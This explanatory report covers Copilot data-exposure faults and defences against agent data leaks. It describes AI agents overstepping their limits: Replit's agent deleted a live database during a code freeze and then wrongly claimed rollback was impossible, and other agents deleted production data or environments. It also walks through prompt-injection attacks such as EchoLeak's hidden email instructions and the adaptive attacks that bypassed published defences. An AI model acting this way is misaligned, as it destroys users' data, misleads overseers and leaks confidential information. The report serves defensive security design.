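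Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which a rule worked. The author sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, to find information on the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its label.

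### The fault known as CW1226324

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such rules. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324. It blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that messages in those two folders presumably include whole threads, with emails from other people.

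Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and contacted some affected users to check that it worked, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries*. The rollout was still under way on 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish it by 24 February. Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement GMX also carried, that it had deployed a "configuration update" to enterprise customers worldwide.

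These statements did not give the number of organisations affected or explain the coding error. They also left unclear whether a software update had introduced the fault or it had existed from the start. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wanted Microsoft to clarify this in a post-incident report. If the fault dated from the first preview of the email rules, Copilot could have been summarising confidential messages for seven months before anyone reported it.

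A company that wanted to know what Copilot had summarised would have had to investigate for itself. Microsoft says its audit log shows that Copilot ran a search but does not include the text of the question or the answer. Investigators have to get that text from eDiscovery, a tool for finding evidence in a company's records.

### Was it a leak?

Microsoft says that its access controls stayed intact and that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, but it conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls the point about access true but irrelevant, because the companies' rules concerned whether the AI could process the emails, regardless of who was asking.

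Microsoft is right that this was much less serious than showing one employee's email to another. People who read summaries of their own messages learn nothing new, so the direct damage was probably small. But companies have other reasons to keep Copilot away from confidential email. If a client's contract forbids a bank to process the client's affairs with AI, the bank is in breach as soon as Copilot summarises an email about them, even if only the email's author reads the summary. A prompt injection could also expose anything Copilot reads. Researchers showed this in 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack that used an email to make Copilot leak data. TechRepublic therefore has the stronger argument about whether the control failed.

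Encryption would have been a poor backup to the DLP rule. Whoever encrypts a message always keeps the right to copy its text, so Copilot can return the message to them. Most messages in a person's Sent Items and Drafts are ones they wrote, so the DLP rule was almost the only protection in the two folders where it failed.

The administrators had no obvious way to prevent this. A customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the company's protections were (Banerjee, 2026, *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect an organisation's data from changes in the code of Microsoft or any other provider.

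Customers can at least detect such faults sooner. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros learned of this one from a reader's comment, even though the writer's own organisation was affected. The bank could turn the Project Bunny test into a daily check by placing a labelled email in every folder of a test mailbox, each with a different invented project name. A script would ask Copilot about each project and alert the security team if Copilot returned any of the emails' content. If it covered Sent Items, this check would probably have caught the fault on its first day.

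### What a label can and cannot enforce

Even when everything works as designed, the same label has different effects in different places. Microsoft documents several gaps:

| Where | What the label or DLP rule does not stop |
|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Excluded items can still appear among the citations; DLP does not scan files that users upload with a question |
| Email and calendar | The rule does not cover emails sent before 2025 or calendar invitations |
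| Teams | Copilot does not recognise labels on chats and meetings |
| Channel Agent, an assistant for a Teams channel | DLP rules cannot stop it from summarising labelled files |
| Edge, Microsoft's browser | Without DLP in Edge, Copilot can use encrypted text in the open tab that the user has no right to copy |

The Channel Agent gap is arguably worse than CW1226324. The agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not of everyone else in the channel, so if the finance director asks about a restricted file, a trainee in the same channel can read the answer. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off, which a bank with confidential files in Teams should probably do.

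The upload gap exists even when Copilot has no fault. An employee who finds that Copilot won't summarise a labelled report may be able to download it and attach it to a question. Most people who do this will just want to finish their work.

Another label setting stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's content to Copilot and similar services. It also disables text prediction and some warnings about sensitive data. It is unclear how far the block extends. Bertram quotes Microsoft as saying the content remains available in Teams and Copilot Chat, but also cites a test in which Copilot Chat could name such a file but not summarise it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) likewise says Copilot can find these files but not extract their content. The bank would have to test the setting in each application.

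Microsoft has closed some gaps. The DLP rules did not previously cover labelled Office files saved on a laptop, but Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that they would cover every storage location. According to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), files that Copilot creates have also inherited the highest label among their sources since July 2026, so a report based on a Highly Confidential file is also labelled Highly Confidential.

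None of this helps with unlabelled files. Microsoft plans to exclude sensitive but unlabelled files and emails from the answers of Cowork, another of its assistants, with an estimated date of January 2027 (WindowsForum, *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails*, 2026). New rules can also be slow to take effect. Microsoft allows up to four hours for a change to reach Copilot, but Redmond, in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (2026), found that some took much longer, so the bank should test a rule before telling its lawyers that it works.

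### Filtering results or leaving data out

A DLP rule is a filter. Copilot's search can still find the labelled file, so software has to keep its content out of every answer. The bank can exclude one file and leave the rest of the folder available. Copilot loses little usefulness, because it can still point the analyst to the excluded file, and the analyst can open it. But a single fault in the filter can expose every file it protects.

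Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery is another filter. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that it hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search but keeps the site's files in the index so that eDiscovery still works. People with permission can still open the files. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can need over a week to take full effect. Copilot could also return files from a hidden site if the user had recently opened them, until Microsoft (2026) announced the end of this exception in July.

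An administrator can leave a SharePoint site out of the company's index altogether by stopping it from appearing in search results. This is safer, because a company-wide search can't find the site's content even if a filter breaks. But employees can't find it through ordinary search either, since Microsoft doesn't let administrators remove a site from Copilot's index alone. A compliance officer looking for an old report would have to know where it was. The setting doesn't apply to mailboxes, so it could not have protected the emails in CW1226324.

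For email, the bank would need a separate system with no connection to Copilot. It might use one for takeover talks and whistleblowers' complaints, where a single exposure could be disastrous. A coding error in Copilot could not expose messages that Copilot had no way to reach. However, staff would have to use two systems and search each separately. They could also undo the separation by opening a document from the second system in Word, because Copilot can read an open file wherever it is stored. Double Key Encryption would prevent that. It requires two keys, one of which the bank holds, so Microsoft can't decrypt the file alone and Copilot doesn't work on it even when it is open. But the bank would have to run its own key service and do without Copilot for those files.

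Most of these controls require the bank to list what Copilot may not use, so any site the bank forgets remains available. With an older feature, Restricted SharePoint Search, administrators instead listed up to 100 sites that company-wide search could return. Beyond those, Copilot could use only a person's own files and those shared directly with them. A forgotten site was missing from the results, which is usually a much less serious mistake. But 100 sites is very few for a large bank, and Microsoft will retire the feature by 31 January 2027, according to Berry (2024), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results*.

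Leaving data out also makes answers less reliable. Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery can lead to inaccurate or incomplete results. If the analyst asks whether the bank has any dispute with a supplier, and the only emails about one are in the separate system, Copilot might correctly answer that it found no dispute, even though the bank has one. The bank should tell staff which kinds of material Copilot can't search.

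A filter and regular tests are probably enough for most confidential files. A separate system makes sense for the small amount of material that the bank could not risk exposing even once.

### Summaries that are wrong or incomplete

A summary can also do harm by misleading someone who is allowed to read it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on sources ranging from science papers to EU laws. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The human summaries did better on faithfulness to the source and on useful information. The GPT and Claude summaries did better on coherence, so they read more smoothly despite being somewhat less reliable.

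There are stronger models now, and none of the sources were office emails, so these results don't give an error rate for Copilot. They do suggest that a reader shouldn't judge a summary by how well it reads.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check. For example, a client might agree by email to settle a dispute if the bank pays by Friday. A summary that reports only the agreement would contain no false statement, but the bank could miss the deadline and lose the settlement.

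*OmitEHR* (2026) suggests that important omissions are common in AI-written medical summaries. Software searched 25 summaries of hospital stays for likely omissions, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically important omission. But they often disagreed about what a summary could leave out. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 candidates, while both accepted only 71.

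The physicians in Stanford's review reported omissions in only 25% of summaries. The summaries and methods differed, but part of the gap may be that people find more omissions when given a list of candidates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which physicians without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

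Models can also misread figures. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had to check whether the number of engaged users had grown more than the average session duration had. It compared the percentage growth in users with the latest duration instead of the growth in duration, which is meaningless. An analyst who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect the error.

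### When to check the source

A citation makes a claim easier to check but doesn't prove it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 quoted enough evidence for 37.1% of its claims. When an AI judge searched the sections that the model had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the weakly cited claims had a basis in the source, but a reader who saw only the quotations could not have told which ones.

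How much an analyst should check a summary depends on what they will do next. An analyst who is only deciding which of 40 threads to read first can rely on the summaries, because a mistake there does little harm. Before paying an invoice or advising a client, the analyst should open the cited document and check any amount, deadline or condition the decision depends on. This usually takes a minute or two.

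Citations don't help when a decision depends on the summary being complete. If a lawyer needs to know whether any client objected to a change, a summary that mentions no objection is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The lawyer still has to read the emails, which takes up most of the time Copilot would have saved. The UK's Department for Business and Trade concluded from its trial that Copilot could save staff time, but that staff needed training to manage its risks. The bank's training should cover which tasks still require someone to read the original.

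## The Agents Rule of Two and CaMeL as ways to limit data leaks

The labelling fault let Copilot summarise confidential emails for people who could already read them. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers had found in Copilot a year earlier, was potentially much worse because an outsider could have used it to steal a company's data. Developers can guard against such leaks by limiting what an agent can do in one session, or by tracking where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

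### EchoLeak

According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, an outsider could carry out the attack by sending an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot processed the email, it could follow the instructions, search the company data it had access to and disclose what it found, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot also hid the source of the instructions, so the employee could not trace what had happened.

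This was another confused deputy problem, since the outsider had no access to the data but Copilot did. Removing the employee's outdated permissions would have reduced what an attacker could take but would not have stopped the attack.

The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and had fixed them by the time Aim published its findings in June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because this kind of flaw was new to Microsoft's teams. Customers didn't have to install anything.

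Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited it in the wild. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, shows that CISA also listed the flaw's exploitation as "none" three days after publication. CISA may have relied on Microsoft for this, because outsiders could not search every customer's logs. In the same record, Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rates it at 7.5.

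ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, a similar, later flaw in Copilot that also involved prompt injection and could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so security filters might not have recognised it as dangerous.

### The lethal trifecta

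The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for whether an agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

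Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to reach the model, and external communication to get the data out.

External communication includes loading an image from a website as well as sending email, because the request for the image can contain data. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the particular route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who connect tools from several sources themselves. The GitHub attack that exposed private repositories needed only one connector, because that connector could read strangers' posts, open private code and publish changes.

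Willison doubts that filters can solve the problem, even when vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

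Newer models such as Opus 5 are harder to trick. But an agent that lacks one of Willison's three ingredients can't leak data in this way even if the attacker tricks its model every time.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns stolen data, but an attacker might instead want an agent to delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

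- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta took the name from *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It warns developers about code that handles untrustworthy input, uses an unsafe programming language and runs with high privilege.

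The limit applies to a session because earlier text stays in the model's context window, the material it uses to produce its next output. If the bank's agent reads a malicious web page and opens a contract five minutes later, the instructions on the page can still affect how it handles the contract. Starting a new session with an empty context window removes those instructions.

Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session, provided the change can't complete an attack. For example, the bank's agent could research a supplier on the open web with no access to internal files, then switch to reading the bank's contracts with that supplier with all external communication turned off. The switch has to be permanent, because if the agent could go back online after reading the contracts, a web page it had visited earlier could make it disclose them.

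### Applying the rule to an email summariser

Suppose the bank has an assistant that summarises incoming email, looks up earlier messages for context and sends replies. It has all three properties, so an outsider could use an email to get it to forward the contents of the mailbox. The bank can remove any one of these properties.

The bank could remove untrusted input by having the assistant process messages only from trusted senders, such as colleagues. The assistant would then ignore new clients, unfamiliar suppliers and most complaints, which are often the messages staff most need help with. Some risk would remain, because a colleague might forward a stranger's email or lose control of their account.

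Removing sensitive data is even more restrictive. Meta's example is an assistant in a test environment, where an attack would have no meaningful effect. A less drastic version might let the assistant read only the message it is handling, but then it couldn't tell that a client's request contradicted one from last week. In a bank, even that one message may be confidential, so this version might not satisfy the rule.

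The third option is to stop the assistant from changing anything or contacting anyone outside. It can still read the whole mailbox and show a summary to the employee, who writes and sends any reply. Meta also accepts an assistant that sends messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Blocking these actions entirely is the best choice for a summariser, because summarising doesn't require sending anything. The bank must make sure that the summary window doesn't load images from outside addresses, since the requests for them could carry data out.

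If staff sometimes want the assistant to send a reply, the bank could make the sending tool available only for that task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding risky tools from a model until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. The assistant would have no sending tool to misuse while reading a stranger's email. It would get the tool once the employee had asked for a reply and confirmed the recipient.

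In Iyer and Babu's tests, this method stopped planted instructions from triggering the risky tools they targeted, and the agents could still complete tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when a planted instruction could forge the authorisation, so the confirmation must come from the employee, not from anything in the email. The method also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool after the employee has authorised it, for instance by putting confidential details in a reply to the right person.

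### Can an agent with two properties still cause harm?

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but disagreed with the original diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things could still do damage, even without access to sensitive data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts access to any sensitive system, not only to private data. An agent without that access can change only things that matter little to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

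This answers the objection, but the rule then works only if someone correctly identifies every sensitive system. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, the gym's booking system held no obvious secrets, yet the assistant used it to remove another customer from a waiting list. A developer who overlooks such a system could follow the rule and still deploy a harmful agent.

An agent that reads untrusted input and sensitive data can also cause harm without sending anything. A fraudulent email could make the bank's summariser report that a supplier has changed its account number, and an employee might then pay the fraudster. The Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence result of prompt injection. That classification is often right, but a bank could lose a lot of money because of a false account number.

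An agent that reads only trusted input can still make mistakes. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems and uses only material from approved authors. It would comply with the rule, yet it could delete the wrong database without any attacker. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and does not replace least privilege. It also warns that users may confirm a request without thinking. The next sections examine how reliable human approval is.

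The rule is most useful as a quick check on a design. A developer can apply it in a few minutes, without measuring how often attacks on the model succeed. But it treats everything in a session alike. If an assistant has read a stranger's email and a client's file, it needs approval to send anything, even a meeting reminder that contains nothing from either.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is more precise. It checks individual pieces of data, so it can let the reminder through and stop the client's file. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between one model that plans the task and has access to tools, and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

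Suppose an analyst at the bank writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. Its name and his email address are in the notes." CaMeL would handle the request, adapted from Google DeepMind's own example, like this:

1. The planning model sees the analyst's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
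2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs information from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the reading model. The reading model returns the name and the address, and the planning model never sees either.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each piece of data to record where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address has a tag showing that it came from the notes, and the document has a tag listing its permitted readers.
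5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the tags against the bank's policy. If Bob may read the document, it goes out. If not, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the analyst to approve it.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to send the bank's client list to a stranger. The instruction can't add this step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The attacker might instead try to get the reading model to return the stranger's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent Bob's document to the stranger, a weakness that Google DeepMind identified. CaMeL stops the message at the last step, because the stranger is not a permitted reader.

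CaMeL works rather like the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. It separates instructions from outside text with a boundary that ordinary software enforces between two models, instead of one within a single LLM.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

Google DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which include planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL typically used almost three times as many tokens. If the bank spent £1,000 a month on tokens for an unprotected agent, the same work might cost nearly £3,000 with CaMeL.

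The bank could recover some of that by using a smaller, cheaper model for reading, which is easier than planning. Willison adds that the reading model could run on the employee's computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then see the employee's requests but not the emails and files.

CaMeL restricts which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but it doesn't ensure that the content is correct. An attacker who planted text in the meeting notes could make the reading model return the name of a different document. If Bob is also allowed to read that document, CaMeL sends it. An email could also make the reading model produce a false summary, such as one with a fraudster's account number.

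The guarantee also depends on the bank's policies. Someone has to decide who may read each kind of document, write these decisions as rules and update them when people change jobs. The oversharing that Copilot exposed suggests that large companies often get this wrong. If a board paper's list of readers includes the whole company, CaMeL will let an agent send the paper to any employee. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

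Strict policies could lead to approval fatigue if CaMeL often has to ask the analyst about addresses the bank's policy doesn't recognise, such as a new client's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because of user fatigue and the work of maintaining policies.

### Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft researchers developed a similar system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

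When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If it combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Software then checks each action against two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. The summary could go to Ben and Carla, for instance, but not to a group chat that includes Ana.

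If the agent read every email it retrieved, it could take no further consequential actions after the first untrusted one. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and the planning model uses the name without seeing the text. For example, the planning model can forward email 1 to the analyst. If it needs a summary, a separate model with no tools writes one, and FIDES stores that under a name too.

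CaMeL's planning model writes its program at the start, but the planning model in FIDES chooses each step after the previous one has run. The FIDES approach helps when the next step depends on what an email says. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The model without tools reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planning model adds the meeting without reading the details. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer or a fake calendar entry, but couldn't get the agent to email the client list.

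Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. An ordinary agent with no checks carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules turned off and none with them turned on. Adding the rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but made the agent much less useful. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

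| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES therefore made up only a small part of the drop caused by the rules. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16. FIDES did badly on travel partly because GPT-4o had trouble working with stored text, and FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with o1.

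Even a better model cannot complete all the lost tasks, because the rules forbid some of them. In many of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES treats a genuine bill the same as a prompt injection that requests a payment, since both are untrusted text that would influence a consequential action. A bank that wants its agent to pay bills would need a different safeguard for those payments, such as human approval or a fixed rule that each bill must match an existing order.

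The finding that no attacks succeeded also depends on a manual check, in which Costa and colleagues reclassified three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes. The cases they reclassified across the various agents included actions that the rules permitted and attacks that only altered text. Not counting such cases is reasonable if the aim is to stop forbidden actions, but a company might still care about an altered message.

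The researchers also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but it meant the labels always covered the data that attackers would use. A bank would have to work out for itself which data an outsider could influence. If it labelled a shared calendar as trusted and forgot that clients could send invitations, FIDES would let through instructions in an invitation.

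FIDES does not prevent every indirect leak either. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential contract contains a penalty clause. A supplier who knew how the agent worked could infer that the clause exists from receiving the email, even if the email did not mention it. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because doing so would essentially stop an agent from communicating publicly after reading anything confidential.

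### Tracking data across several agents

Companies that use several agents need to follow data from one to another. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SEAgent, a system that labels each agent, tool and database in advance and records how information moves between them. It then applies fixed rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, SEAgent could in principle block a payment that began with a stranger's email, even if two trusted agents had handled the email first.

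Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent and that it completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. That would be a much better result than FIDES achieved, but the two are hard to compare. Ji and colleagues measured security on AgentDojo and another set of attacks, but measured usefulness on two different sets of tasks. Their results therefore don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent could complete while blocking the benchmark's attacks, which is the measure on which FIDES lost the most.

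SEAgent also assumes that an agent's tools come from a trusted source, so it might not stop an attack through a compromised tool like the one in the procurement scenario.

The attacks in AgentDojo are prepared in advance, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that results against such attacks are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined opponent. This matters less for CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent than for filters, because rewording an attack doesn't change the rules that ordinary software enforces. An attacker would instead look for a wrong label, a careless policy or a bug. The Copilot labelling fault was such a bug, so the bank should regularly test these systems with planted instructions and harmless decoy files.

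### Choosing a method for the bank

The bank doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES for an assistant that only summarises email. Leaving out the sending tool and blocking outside images takes little effort and prevents the assistant from sending the mailbox to an outsider. Tracking data is more worthwhile for an assistant that answers hundreds of routine client emails a day, because it needs all three of Meta's properties and nobody could carefully approve every reply.

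The bank would also have to narrow what such an assistant does. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks to make them safer. The assistant might, for example, confirm appointments, send standard forms to addresses already in the client's file, and pass everything else to an employee. A client who writes from a new address would have to wait for a person to reply.

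## Replit, Amazon and coding agents with production access

Coding agents can do serious damage even when nobody attacks them. Replit lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. In July 2025, its coding agent deleted a customer's live database. That December, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in an incident involving Amazon's own coding agent. Both agents could change a production system directly, as the bank's coding agent can.

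### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the production system was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and it kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

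When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated his instructions. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because an LLM can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted. The agent also wrote, incorrectly, that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work in this case, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation said a rollback also reversed database changes. After an incident, the bank should check logs and documentation before it believes the agent.

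### Why the written freeze failed

The freeze existed only as text in the model's prompt, repeated in eleven warnings. It may have made a destructive command less likely, but the agent still had access to the database, and the database did not enforce the freeze.

Ordinary software can enforce a freeze. If the bank wants no changes over a holiday weekend, it could revoke the agent's permission to write to the production database on Friday evening and set its release system to reject every change. If the agent then tried to delete a table, the database would return an error. Engineers could still make urgent repairs through the bank's emergency access.

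### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

Separate databases would have made the most difference. SaaStr had not realised that its test version and its live app shared one database. Replit now gives each environment its own DATABASE_URL, the setting that tells a program which database to use. It points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The same deletion command would now destroy test records while customers kept using the app. Developers can also test changes to a database's structure without touching live data, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

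Changes still have to reach production, and releasing the agent's code could delete live data if, for example, it removes a column from the customer table. But the bank can review each release beforehand, which is much easier than supervising every command in a development session. The bank should also fill the development database with invented records, since a copy of real customer data would create a new confidentiality risk.

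The separation must not depend on the agent knowing which database it is using. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and presents the case as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can do. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in the browser tests, so a model that is very good at resisting attackers can still make a disastrous mistake.

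Restore points, which are saved copies of a system from particular moments, limit the damage after a deletion. In the Opus 5 case, backups recovered only part of the data. If the bank copied its database at midnight and an agent deleted the database at 3 p.m., the copy would lack 15 hours of payments. The bank could recover those only if it kept a separate log of every transaction. The copies and the log need to be stored where the agent cannot access them, and the bank should practise restoring data from them.

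In a planning-only mode, the agent can discuss a change but not make it. This would have suited Lemkin's code freeze, provided Replit's software withheld the agent's tools rather than just telling the model not to use them. The protection ends when the user switches the mode off so that the agent can make changes.

People can't make up for missing controls by watching an agent closely. In April 2026, an agent wiped three months of customer data belonging to PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, according to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026). A kill switch like the one Stanford requires would have been little use because nobody was likely to press it in time. The company's founder blamed the AI tools, while many people online blamed the founder.

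### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that a system AWS customers use had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources that a service runs on. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

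Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that no customers had contacted it about the problem and that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. That region was in mainland China. Amazon also told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

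The Financial Times also reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two disruptions at AWS. Amazon called this "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be partly about which division it happened in.

### Why permissions matter on either account

In the Financial Times's account, Kiro chose a drastic solution to a problem that may have had a less destructive one, while Amazon says an engineer had permissions that they should not have had. In both accounts, an agent working with that engineer's permissions was able to delete a production environment. Applying least privilege here too, by giving Kiro a role that could read the settings and propose changes but not delete anything, would have prevented the outage whether the model or the engineer was at fault.

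Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a manual action. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, cites a much larger AWS disruption in October 2025, in which a timing error in automated software erased the network address of a database service. Amazon's published explanation involved no AI-written code. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on an LLM will miss the mechanism that caused it.

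But the argument does not rule out that Kiro made a difference. An agent can choose to delete an environment when its user never considered doing so, whereas an engineer who deletes one by hand has at least made that decision. To find out whether agents raise the risk, Amazon would have to compare how often changes go wrong with and without agents, and neither account of the outage includes those figures.

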